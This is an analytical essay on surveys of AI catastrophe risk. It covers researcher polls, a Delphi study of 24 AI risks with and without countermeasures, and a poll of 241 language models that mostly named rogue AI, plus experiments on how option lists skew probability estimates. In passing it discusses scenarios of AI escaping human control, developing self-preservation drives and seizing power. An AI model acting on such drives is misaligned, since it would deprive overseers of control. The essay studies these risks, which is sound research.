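O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term dangers. But the figure is low partly because of how the categories were drawn. Someone afraid that humans will lose control of AI could be counted under existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent AI, safety or disempowerment. Those five shares sum to 12%, slightly more than malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could count in several categories and some of these fears had little to do with extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat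 of AI?*, acknowledges that the 3% is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

The categories at the top of the table are just as hard to interpret. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says that few of the people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so it was often unclear who would do what, or whether the person doing it would mean any harm. One person whose answer was put under "misuse" called AI a powerful tool that could be misused "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. Another, whose answer was put under "malicious use", complained about profit-hungry corporations. Few of these people seem to have had an engineered plague in mind, so their answers are of little use for estimating how much existential risk comes from misuse.

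### Why worries and probabilities can point in opposite directions

The 3% from the open question is not directly comparable to the median of 5% from the 2023 survey, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Suppose a hundred researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity and are almost certain that it will fill elections with fake videos. If each were asked for one worry, 97 might name the videos, which they have already seen, and three might name extinction. Only 3% would then have put existential risk first, although all one hundred see a 5% chance of it.

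Conversely, a person who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction might still name it as their greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad. People's worries depend not only on how likely they think a harm is, but also on how soon they expect it, how bad it would be and whether they can imagine it happening to them.

Because the survey asked for only one worry, it also leaves out whatever researchers would have ranked second. If existential risk were every researcher's second-greatest worry, its share would be zero. The survey therefore cannot support the subtitle of Karanam's article, which answers whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat with "Our survey suggests not". It shows only that other worries come to mind first.

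The two surveys agree where their questions were similar. Respondents in 2023 also rated false information and harmful uses of AI above scenarios involving misaligned systems. In the London survey, about 5% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar division among 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. Those who believed that future AI systems would have no goals of their own also tended to believe that humans could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophic risk was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Of all respondents,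 35% agreed that humans could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

Field did not ask anyone to divide the risk among causes, but each outlook suggests a division. If AI remains a tool, nearly all the danger comes from the people who use it, and money for alignment research would do little to prevent a catastrophe. If AI becomes an agent, takeover could account for most of the danger. But many experts probably hold a mixture of these beliefs, since Field drew the two outlooks from correlations that could be as weak as 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. People with the tool outlook also knew less about safety research. Field thinks unfamiliarity influences how much risk people see, but people who see little risk also have less reason to read the research.

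Respondents' professions also affect their answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, conducted between April and July 2026. Seventy-two percent placed adversarial misuse among the top three AI threats to US national security, more than chose any other threat. This would be expected even if they also feared an AI takeover, because their work is largely about adversaries and the question concerned the security of one country.

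A third of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. The 72% score for misuse is therefore not its share of the risk. The score would have been 100% even if everyone had ranked misuse third, behind two forms of lost control.

### Asking 241 language models

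In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave the first version of the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers on November 6, 2026. Each model gave a probability and a 90% range, chose the most likely primary cause from four options and briefly explained its answer. Kauk ran every query five times and randomized the order of the causes.

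The models' median answer was 10% and their mean was 10.2%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% and 70% for the researchers. The models' choices of cause were even more uniform.

| Cause | What the option covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | Humans can't control systems far more intelligent than they are | 88% |
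| AI race | Competition leads companies or armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it | 10% |
| Organisational failure | Accidents, leaks, thefts and poor safety culture | 1% |
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI for mass harm, propaganda or surveillance | About 0% |

These percentages show how often each cause came first, not how the models would divide the probability of a catastrophe among the causes. Suppose every model gave rogue AI 40% of the probability, an AI race 30%, malicious use 20% and organisational failure 10%. Every model would then choose rogue AI, so rogue AI would get 100% in a survey that allowed one choice.

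With four options, a cause can come first with just over 25% of the probability. Rogue AI's average share could therefore be anywhere from about 22% to 94%. It would be 22% if rogue AI had just over a quarter of the probability in the 88% of answers that named it and none in the rest, and 94% if it had all of the probability in the first group and almost half in the second. Malicious use could have had almost half of the probability and still never come first. The safety researchers surveyed in 2020 could divide the probability, and they gave misaligned AI about half.

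Some of the choices seem to have been close, since for 28% of the combinations of model and reasoning setting, the five runs did not all name the same cause. The options also overlap, as they did in the 2020 survey. For example, a race between companies can end in a takeover. Kauk told the models that the causes can interact and asked for the most important driver, but this leaves unclear what makes one driver more important than another. A gradual loss of control seems to belong under the race option, which mentions dependence on AI and the eventual displacement of humanity.

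The comparison with human researchers has another weakness. The models received the 2023 question word for word, but the same message included detailed descriptions of four ways a catastrophe could happen. The researchers who answered that version had no such list. If naming one cause raised people's answers in 2023, a list of four may have raised the models' answers too.

Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments and thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training developers use to shape models' behaviour. The 2023 question and its results had been public for years and may well have been in the training data. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to things like surveys, experts or forecasters. The choice of rogue AI probably also reflects human writing, because much of what people write about extinction from AI concerns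 systems that escape human control. A funder who counted the 241 models as 241 extra experts would mostly be counting the same human opinions again.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as models simply copying published estimates. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. When models reasoned for longer, their best guess stayed roughly the same, but the upper end of their range rose. Kauk says better models may be drawing partly on knowledge of their own abilities, but that the results don't show this. Expensive models may instead have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, or developers may have trained them differently. Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without published estimates still give similar probabilities.

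## A Delphi study of twenty-four AI risks with and without countermeasures

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues (2026) asked human experts for separate probabilities for 24 AI risks, whereas each language model in Kauk's survey had to name one main cause of catastrophe. The experts estimated each risk twice, once assuming that companies and governments take no new steps against AI risk and once assuming that they take practical, affordable ones. The difference is a rough estimate of how much feasible measures would help, which none of the other surveys described here provides.

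The project is a Delphi study, a format that Clarke considered after running the 2020 survey. The experts gave their first ratings and reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw how the group had answered, read one another's anonymous comments and could revise their ratings. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. To join, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

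The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository and range from toxic content and biased decisions to new weapons and AI systems with goals of their own. Experts gave probabilities only for risks they said they knew about, so 155 rated governance failure but only 34 rated environmental harm.

### Five levels of harm

For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm that the risk might cause between 2025 and 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

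| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
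| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian rule that becomes permanent |

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page of the study's online charts, gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. The 5% is the probability of a catastrophe, and the panel's figure for a risk is the mean of its members' answers. The whole spread also yields a severity score:

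(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Saeri and colleagues use this score to identify the five most severe risks. Because the score also counts lesser harms, the five include false information that AI systems spread by accident (a 12.8% probability of catastrophe) but not AI pursuing its own goals (about 17%). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) incorrectly presented the five as standing out for their higher probabilities.

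As in the 2020 survey, a few very high answers can raise these means. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. Disagreement was especially strong for risks with no track record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

### A low bar for catastrophe

The Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the world's population. The forecasting panel's definition of catastrophe requires 800 times as many deaths. That panel used $100 billion of damage to define a much smaller kind of disaster, but in the Delphi study, a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, as would human extinction. The answers don't show which of these an expert had in mind when giving a risk 20 points at the top level.

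The losses can add up across many events, because the question was about harm from each risk over five years. A panelist quoted by PPC Land, a trade news site, pointed out that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year each lose a year's work to AI, the damage exceeds $1 million. If two million such workers each lost a year's work, the damage would be $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe. That would be a serious recession for the people affected, but it has little in common with a permanent dictatorship, which is at the same level.

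Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. They concede that the harms within each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Axios reported a "one-in-five chance" of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", and mentioned the $100 billion alternative only further down. Even with this low threshold, one in five within five years is a very high estimate. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also say that their panel's answers are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. But the forecast they cite is for AI causing 1,000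 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That requires far fewer deaths but larger losses than the study's definition, so it is a poor check on their numbers.

The estimates may be too high for other reasons. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that worried people may be more willing to take part in such a study. Of the 826 invitations they could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Letting people rate only their own fields may also have raised the estimates, since someone who has spent years studying cyberattacks probably finds them more alarming than most experts do.

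### What the countermeasures would achieve

The table shows the mean probability of a catastrophe from each of six risks by 2030. The relative fall is the percentage by which the countermeasures reduce this probability.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | With countermeasures | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
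| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| Governance failure | 155 | 14% | 5–10% | 4–9 | 30–65% |

Most of these figures are rounded, so the relative falls could be off by a few percentage points. Loss of human agency, the category closest to gradual loss of control, was also between 5% and 10% with countermeasures. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

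The order of the risks under business as usual means little. The 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%), power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%), and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap heavily. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from asking a limited number of experts and don't account for any error the experts share.

The falls are more informative, because the same people rated a given risk both with and without countermeasures. If an expert exaggerates a risk by the same factor both times, the fall in points is too large, but the relative fall is still correct. Severity scores fell for all 24 risks by more than chance would explain.

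The estimated risk from misalignment fell by slightly fewer points than the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, the main misuse category, but by a slightly larger proportion. These differences are too small to show that either problem is easier to reduce. Among the five risks with exact figures, power centralisation fell least on both measures, and one panelist called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". The companies that build AI are often the best placed to profit from it, and their profits help them stay ahead.

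Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems, had the largest relative fall, at 58%. This is surprising because such races are notoriously hard to stop, but the question's wording may explain it. The experts had to assume that organisations and governments were making "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. If they all did so, the race would presumably have eased already. The assumption also removes part of governance failure before anyone estimates how hard it would be to fix. The 58% is therefore an estimate of how much safer a less reckless race would be, and gives little evidence about how to bring one about.

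Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the countermeasures short because they feared that a specific budget would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning they couldn't judge. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. An expert who pictured better content filters and one who pictured licensing laws would both have reported a lower risk, and the mean combines their answers. Business as usual is also unclear. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems until 2027, according to PPC Land, and an expert could reasonably have treated such rules as either existing practice or a new measure.

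Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the probabilities of the likelier catastrophes fell by more percentage points. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high probability may have more room to fall. The study's data can't separate these explanations. Measuring each fall as a percentage of the starting probability roughly corrects for the third, and most of the risks then look similar. Apart from the figure for competitive dynamics, the exact figures in the table are all between 39% and 47%. Feasible measures might work about equally well against misaligned AI, cyberattacks and concentrated power. Many experts may also have had no detailed view and applied a rule of thumb, such as cutting their first answer by a little under half.

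Some written comments on misalignment were much more pessimistic than the 47% fall in this risk would suggest. One expert expected current approaches to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount", and another complained that researchers have no unified theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Others doubted that AI has goals of its own. But the feedback page for this risk shows only 12 comments, from a group of 125 raters, so the commenters may not have been typical.

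These estimates answer a more practical question than Bensinger's in 2021, which compared our world with one that had done two million researcher-years of safety work. But they are for a whole package of measures, so they don't show how much alignment research, regulation and guarding against misuse would each contribute to the fall. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they warn that their ranking is based on perceived danger alone.

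### Why the probabilities are not shares

A conditional split has to sum to 100%. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least 10% and the other six more than 5%, so the 24 probabilities sum to more than 210%. With the more exact figures that Saeri and colleagues give for some risks, the minimum rises to about 260%. Dividing dangerous capabilities' 21.5% by that total would not give a meaningful share, because the categories overlap. Maria's war that ends with AI seizing control fits at least five categories: competitive dynamics, governance failure, weapons, dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals.

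The two categories with the highest probabilities have overlapping definitions. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could help cause mass harm through skills such as deception, weapons development and hacking, whether the immediate cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction, so its 21.5% doesn't belong entirely to either misalignment or misuse. "Weapons and cyberattacks", at 21.0%, covers people using AI to develop weapons or do mass harm. A plague that terrorists design with AI fits both categories, so adding the two percentages would count some of the same attacks twice.

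Saeri and colleagues chose their list partly because its designers meant it to be a partition, but they acknowledge that some of the risks overlap or interact. Several categories also combine things that other surveys separate. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, so it covers parts of both war and misuse. The power centralisation category includes the unequal distribution of AI's benefits, so its 18% covers much more than a takeover by people using AI.

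Even the probability of at least one catastrophe is unclear, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about it. If the other catastrophes happened only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, the probability would be 21.5%. If the 24 risks were independent, it would be about 94%, which few people would believe. Saeri and colleagues think the catastrophes are probably correlated, and they warn readers not to conclude that the panel considers at least one likely.

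All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%. Three risks, including dangerous capabilities, each had about 22%. Because all the experts answered this question, the results don't compare different groups of specialists. But the percentages are shares of people rather than probabilities, like the answers to the London survey's question about researchers' greatest worry, and they add up to more than 100% because each person could choose up to three risks.

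### Risks from AI and risks that merely involve it

The study has attracted little published criticism so far. Peter Slattery, one of its leaders, announced it on a forum for effective altruism in June 2026, in *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*. The only comment, by Vasco Grilo, asks how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would barely change, Grilo suggests, AI may have become associated with every danger without making the world more dangerous. A skeptic raised a similar worry in the 2023 collaboration. The post shows no reply from Slattery.

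Grilo's point applies most clearly to cybercrime, which already did enormous damage without AI. As criminals adopt AI tools, more of that damage counts as a risk from AI, even if the total stays the same. The point applies less to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues its own goals, because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

The second scenario doesn't answer Grilo's objection. Measures aimed at AI could hardly reduce the risks if AI made no difference to them, but they can lower the probability of an AI catastrophe without preventing any catastrophe. For example, if a filter stops a criminal gang from using an AI model to write malware, and the gang does the same damage with older tools, an expert's probability of an AI catastrophe should fall although the world is no safer. Asking about the total risk from cyberattacks, with and without the filter, would avoid this problem.

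### Whom the experts hold responsible

The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Companies that develop general-purpose AI got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got similarly high ratings. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

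The case for holding developers responsible is that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it may reduce several risks at once. It may also be too late to prevent harm once it reaches an ordinary user. One panelist who disagreed, writing about discrimination, compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs.

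Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers will do enough voluntarily, because a company that slows down to make its system safer pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. They want governments to change those incentives through regulation, liability or compulsory insurance. They think safeguards in the models cannot solve power centralisation and inequality, and look to competition policy and labour protections instead. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, adds that one country's rules against dangerous capabilities may not protect it if other countries have none.

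The two groups with the most responsibility could also fail together. Competition gives developers a reason to lobby governments for weaker rules. The ratings don't show which group would make the bigger difference if it acted, because a single score combined an actor's duty and ability to act with its part in causing the harm. For example, a government could get a 5 because it can prevent a cyberattack or because it is building the weapon for one.

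## Experiments on how the list of options changes the answers

The 2020 survey gave safety researchers six options, the Delphi study gave its panel 24 risks, and Kauk gave the language models four causes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that the probabilities people give depend on how such a list divides the possibilities. Most of their experiments concern ordinary topics like cars and the weather, where wrong answers are easier to spot.

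### A car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can fail, for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, and a last branch for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. This is a conditional split, like the one in the 2020 survey.

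Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions for all three groups said that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who kept the missing causes in mind would have counted them under "all other problems", and the last column of the table shows how close each group came to doing so.

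| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the necessary rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The students gave most of the pruned branches' share to the branches still listed. In the first pruned tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

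The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics raised their estimates by 41% of the necessary amount, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. However, only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still did not adjust fully.

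Expertise may protect safety researchers less than it protects mechanics, because mechanics have seen many cars fail for reasons that aren't on a short list, while nobody has seen an existential catastrophe from AI. If the researchers made the same mistake in 2020, their mean of 25% for "other" was too low. The size of the error depends on which important scenarios the list left out, and no one has a full list to compare it with.

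### Naming the parts of an event

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If A and B are the only possibilities:

Judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

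Splitting a cause into named scenarios usually increases its support, because respondents think of evidence for each scenario. Suppose "misaligned AI" and "any other cause" each have 3 units of support for some respondent, who therefore gives each 50%. If the survey replaces "misaligned AI" with three named scenarios that have 2, 1.5 and 1 units, the support for misaligned AI rises to 4.5 and its share to 60%. If the survey instead split "any other cause" into several kinds of war and misuse, the share for misaligned AI would fall below 50%.

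Slovic and colleagues had already seen such an effect in a second fault-tree study. People who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree did, so the list changed the estimated total as well as how people divided it. The same effect may explain why AI researchers in 2023 gave extinction a higher probability when the question named loss of control. It may also be one reason the Delphi panel's 24 separate probabilities imply so much more danger than forecasters' answers to a single question about AI, though the panel's low bar for catastrophe matters too.

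The theory also predicts that when people judge an event against its opposite, the two answers will sum to about 100%. When they judge three or more competing possibilities one at a time, the answers should sum to more, because each time they lump the other possibilities together and give them too little support. If respondents in 2020 considered the scenarios one by one, this could have helped push the sum of the means above 100%.

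A longer list can improve people's answers. Car ignitions do fail, so a tree that reminds people of this makes their estimates more accurate. For AI scenarios, it is harder to tell a useful reminder from a vivid story. Slovic and colleagues think that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. Their example is a group of geneticists who raised remote risks from newly created organisms in the 1970s and soon regretted it as the public debate grew more alarmed.

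### The pull towards equal shares

People can forget options, and the wording of a question can also change how many they consider. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might be asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day. That sounds like a choice between yes and no, which suggests a probability of 50%. Asking how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday brings seven days to mind, which suggests one in seven, although the two questions mean the same thing.

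Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested pairs of questions like this in 2003, and Ding and Feldman summarise their results in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*. Exactly the equal share was the answer of 49% of people when the wording brought the whole set to mind, and of 19% with the yes-or-no wording. The effect persisted when people had some evidence. Participants who read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant gave a median estimate of 40% for the applicant's chance of success with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the other. The wording also seemed to affect choices for real rewards, since 23% took a risky bet when its description suggested two outcomes and 11% did when it suggested many.

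Those groups were small, with 20 to 74 people each. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans and found the effect again, but weaker, in most of the judgment questions. They found no consistent support for it in one of the questions about judgment under ignorance or in the betting study.

Professional decision analysts often draw up a partition and ask for the probability of each event in it. Fox and Robert Clemen examined this method in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) and report that the answers were systematically biased towards equal probabilities for all the events. They suspect that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. This bias remains even when a good partition prevents double counting.

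*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* describes two studies in which the list of options still affected people's answers when they gave a lower and an upper probability instead of one number. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way options were grouped also affected how people divided money among beneficiaries, though less so when people had strong preferences. So when participants in the 2022 tournament divided a hypothetical $10,000 among risks, the amount they gave to pandemics could have depended on whether natural and engineered pandemics were listed separately.

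The pull towards equal shares cannot by itself explain the fault-tree results. Each pruned tree had four options, so completely equal shares would have lowered "other" only to 25%, but the students gave it 14.0% and 22.7%. They must also have forgotten the causes the tree left out, or at least given them little thought.

### Did the list flatten the 2020 results?

The means for the five named scenarios in 2020 were all within two points of an equal share, 16.7%, and it's natural to suspect that the list produced this result. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* offers a simple model for testing the suspicion. It treats an answer as a blend of what a person believes and an equal share:

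Answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × equal share

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. In this example, w is 0.3, and a respondent believes that misaligned AI has 40% of the probability and that war, misuse and other causes have 20% each. One version of the survey lists misaligned AI as one of four options. The other splits it into three scenarios, as the real survey did, which makes six options.

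| Cause | Belief | Answer with four options | Answer with six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, in total | 40% | 35.5% | 43% |
| War | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |
| Misuse | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |
| Other | 20% | 21.5% | 19% |

Splitting the misaligned AI option into three adds 7.5 percentage points to its total, although the respondent's beliefs are the same. In this model the increase is 25 points multiplied by w, whatever the respondent believes, because misaligned AI's equal share rises from a quarter to a half.

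The individual answers from 2020 limit how strong the pull can have been. With six options, a pull of 0.3 adds 5 points to every answer, so nobody with a stronger pull could answer 5% or less. About half of the respondents gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios. The limit is looser for the other half, many of whom gave nothing below 10%, which is compatible with a pull of up to 0.6. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70%, which would be impossible for anyone with a pull stronger than 0.36.

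The flat average therefore seems to come mostly from people who disagreed with one another. Any pull would have hidden some of their disagreement. If w were 0.3 for everyone, answers an average of 13 points from the mean for the "Superintelligence" scenario would correspond to beliefs about 19 points from it.

A partial pull towards equal shares would not change the survey's median estimate of 50% for misaligned AI. Three of the six options concern misaligned AI, so their equal share is exactly 50%, and the pull moves answers towards 50% but never across it. Someone who believes 70%, for example, still answers above 50%. The median belief is therefore also 50%. With the four-option list, where the equal share is 25%, a pull of 0.3 would have lowered the same researchers' median answer to 42.5%, and a reader would have concluded that they attributed less than half of the risk to misaligned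 AI.

This defence of the 50% assumes that people have a fixed belief and that the list only distorts how they report it. The fault-tree results suggest that a list also influences which causes people think of, and the blend model leaves that out.

### Percentages, odds and reference points

Probability estimates can also change when the list stays the same and only the answer format differs. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which four groups estimated how deadly 13 conditions are. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition die of it. Another estimated how many people survive for each one who dies, which can be converted to the same unit. For heart attacks, the first group's answer was about 13,000 deaths per 100,000 and the other group's was equivalent to 131, while the true figure was 16,250. For influenza, the answers were 393 and 26, and the true figure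 was 1.

The ranking changed less between formats than the numbers did. Strokes, heart attacks and cancer, which were in fact the three deadliest conditions, ranked in the top four with every format.

The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect when it asked several hundred members of the public about human extinction. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the test in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The public's median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. These fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The medians fell to one in 15 million from any cause and one in 30 million from AI, and the AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than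 before.

The second format asked for odds, such as one in a million, and also showed the examples, so either change could have caused the difference in answers. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that asking for odds would be enough, since people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. The examples clearly influenced some participants, because when the institute removed the lowest ones in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest that remained. They may have meant only that AI was very unlikely to kill everyone, but a funder who multiplied their number by the world's population would be using a figure that came from the questionnaire.

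AI's share of the total hardly changed: the AI median was two fifths of the total median in the first pair and half in the second. The comparison is rough, and people who picked the lowest example for both questions would have distorted it. But the public seems to have had a steadier opinion about how AI compares with other dangers than about how large any of them is. This is some reason to trust splits more than totals if the list of causes stays the same.

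When Karger described the test, the institute had not repeated it with superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters would probably be less affected, since they don't confuse a small probability with 1 or 2%. Their median for extinction from natural pathogens was already 0.0018%. Experts in AI have had less practice with small probabilities. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

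### A better questionnaire

A survey should ask for the total probability of a catastrophe before showing anyone a list of causes, because the list can change the total. It could then ask people to write down the causes they have in mind, still before they see the list. Researchers could compare these causes with the later answers to see which ones people forgot or added after seeing the list, and to learn some of what people mean by "other".

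Next, the survey should randomly assign people to different groupings of the same causes. In the worked example, the two versions gave misaligned AI 35.5% and 43%. Dividing the 7.5-point difference by 25 gives the pull of 0.3, and removing this pull from either answer recovers the belief of 40%. With real people, the difference would also include any effect of reminding them of scenarios, so the calculation would probably overstate the pull, but it would still show how much of a result depends on the list.

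Asking about misaligned AI against everything else, then dividing it into scenarios, doesn't avoid the problem. The first question still has two options, so an equal share is 50%, as it was in 2020. No grouping is neutral, so a survey should report results from several groupings. *Support Theory* suggests that asking for frequencies, such as the number of cases out of 100, reduces the amount by which people's answers add up to too much. But the fault-tree question already used frequencies, and people still neglected the missing branches.

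In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, some respondents gave the probability that a milestone would happen by a certain year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a certain probability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the wording affected the answers to every prediction question, so the survey team averaged the answers from the two versions. An average depends less on one arbitrary choice, but both versions could be wrong in the same direction. Karger suggests testing formats on unlikely events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and using the most accurate format for the questions nobody can check. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce better answers.

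Randomly assigning people to different versions of the list requires many respondents. If people's totals for misaligned AI had a standard deviation of 25 points, each version would need about 175 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points. The surveys of AI researchers are large enough for that, but the 2020 survey of safety researchers, with 75 replies, was too small. In such a small field, it would work better to give each person both versions a few weeks apart and ask anyone whose answers differ which answer they would stand by and why.

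## How effort is divided now and how field leaders would change it

Nobody has an exact record of how funders and employers have divided money and people among the possible causes of an AI catastrophe. The available counts sort effort by type of organisation or grant, while the surveys sort risk by type of catastrophe, so the two match only roughly.

### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff at each. In September 2025 the total was about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, including policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical share seems to have fallen from 75% to about 55% in three years.

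Some of that fall probably comes from better counting. In McAleese's newer data, technical staff grow by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Working backwards from 2025 at those rates gives roughly 350 technical and 230 non-technical people in 2022, a technical share of 60%. Governance work has still grown faster, but the change in shares is much smaller than the original estimates suggest.

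The list covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out some people who work on it. An academic who does technical safety research objected that many such people belong to no safety organisation, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. McAleese agreed that the count misses people who spend only part of their time on safety. The count also includes people who do other work. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff listed there worked on the governance of very advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, once with 10 people and once with 40.

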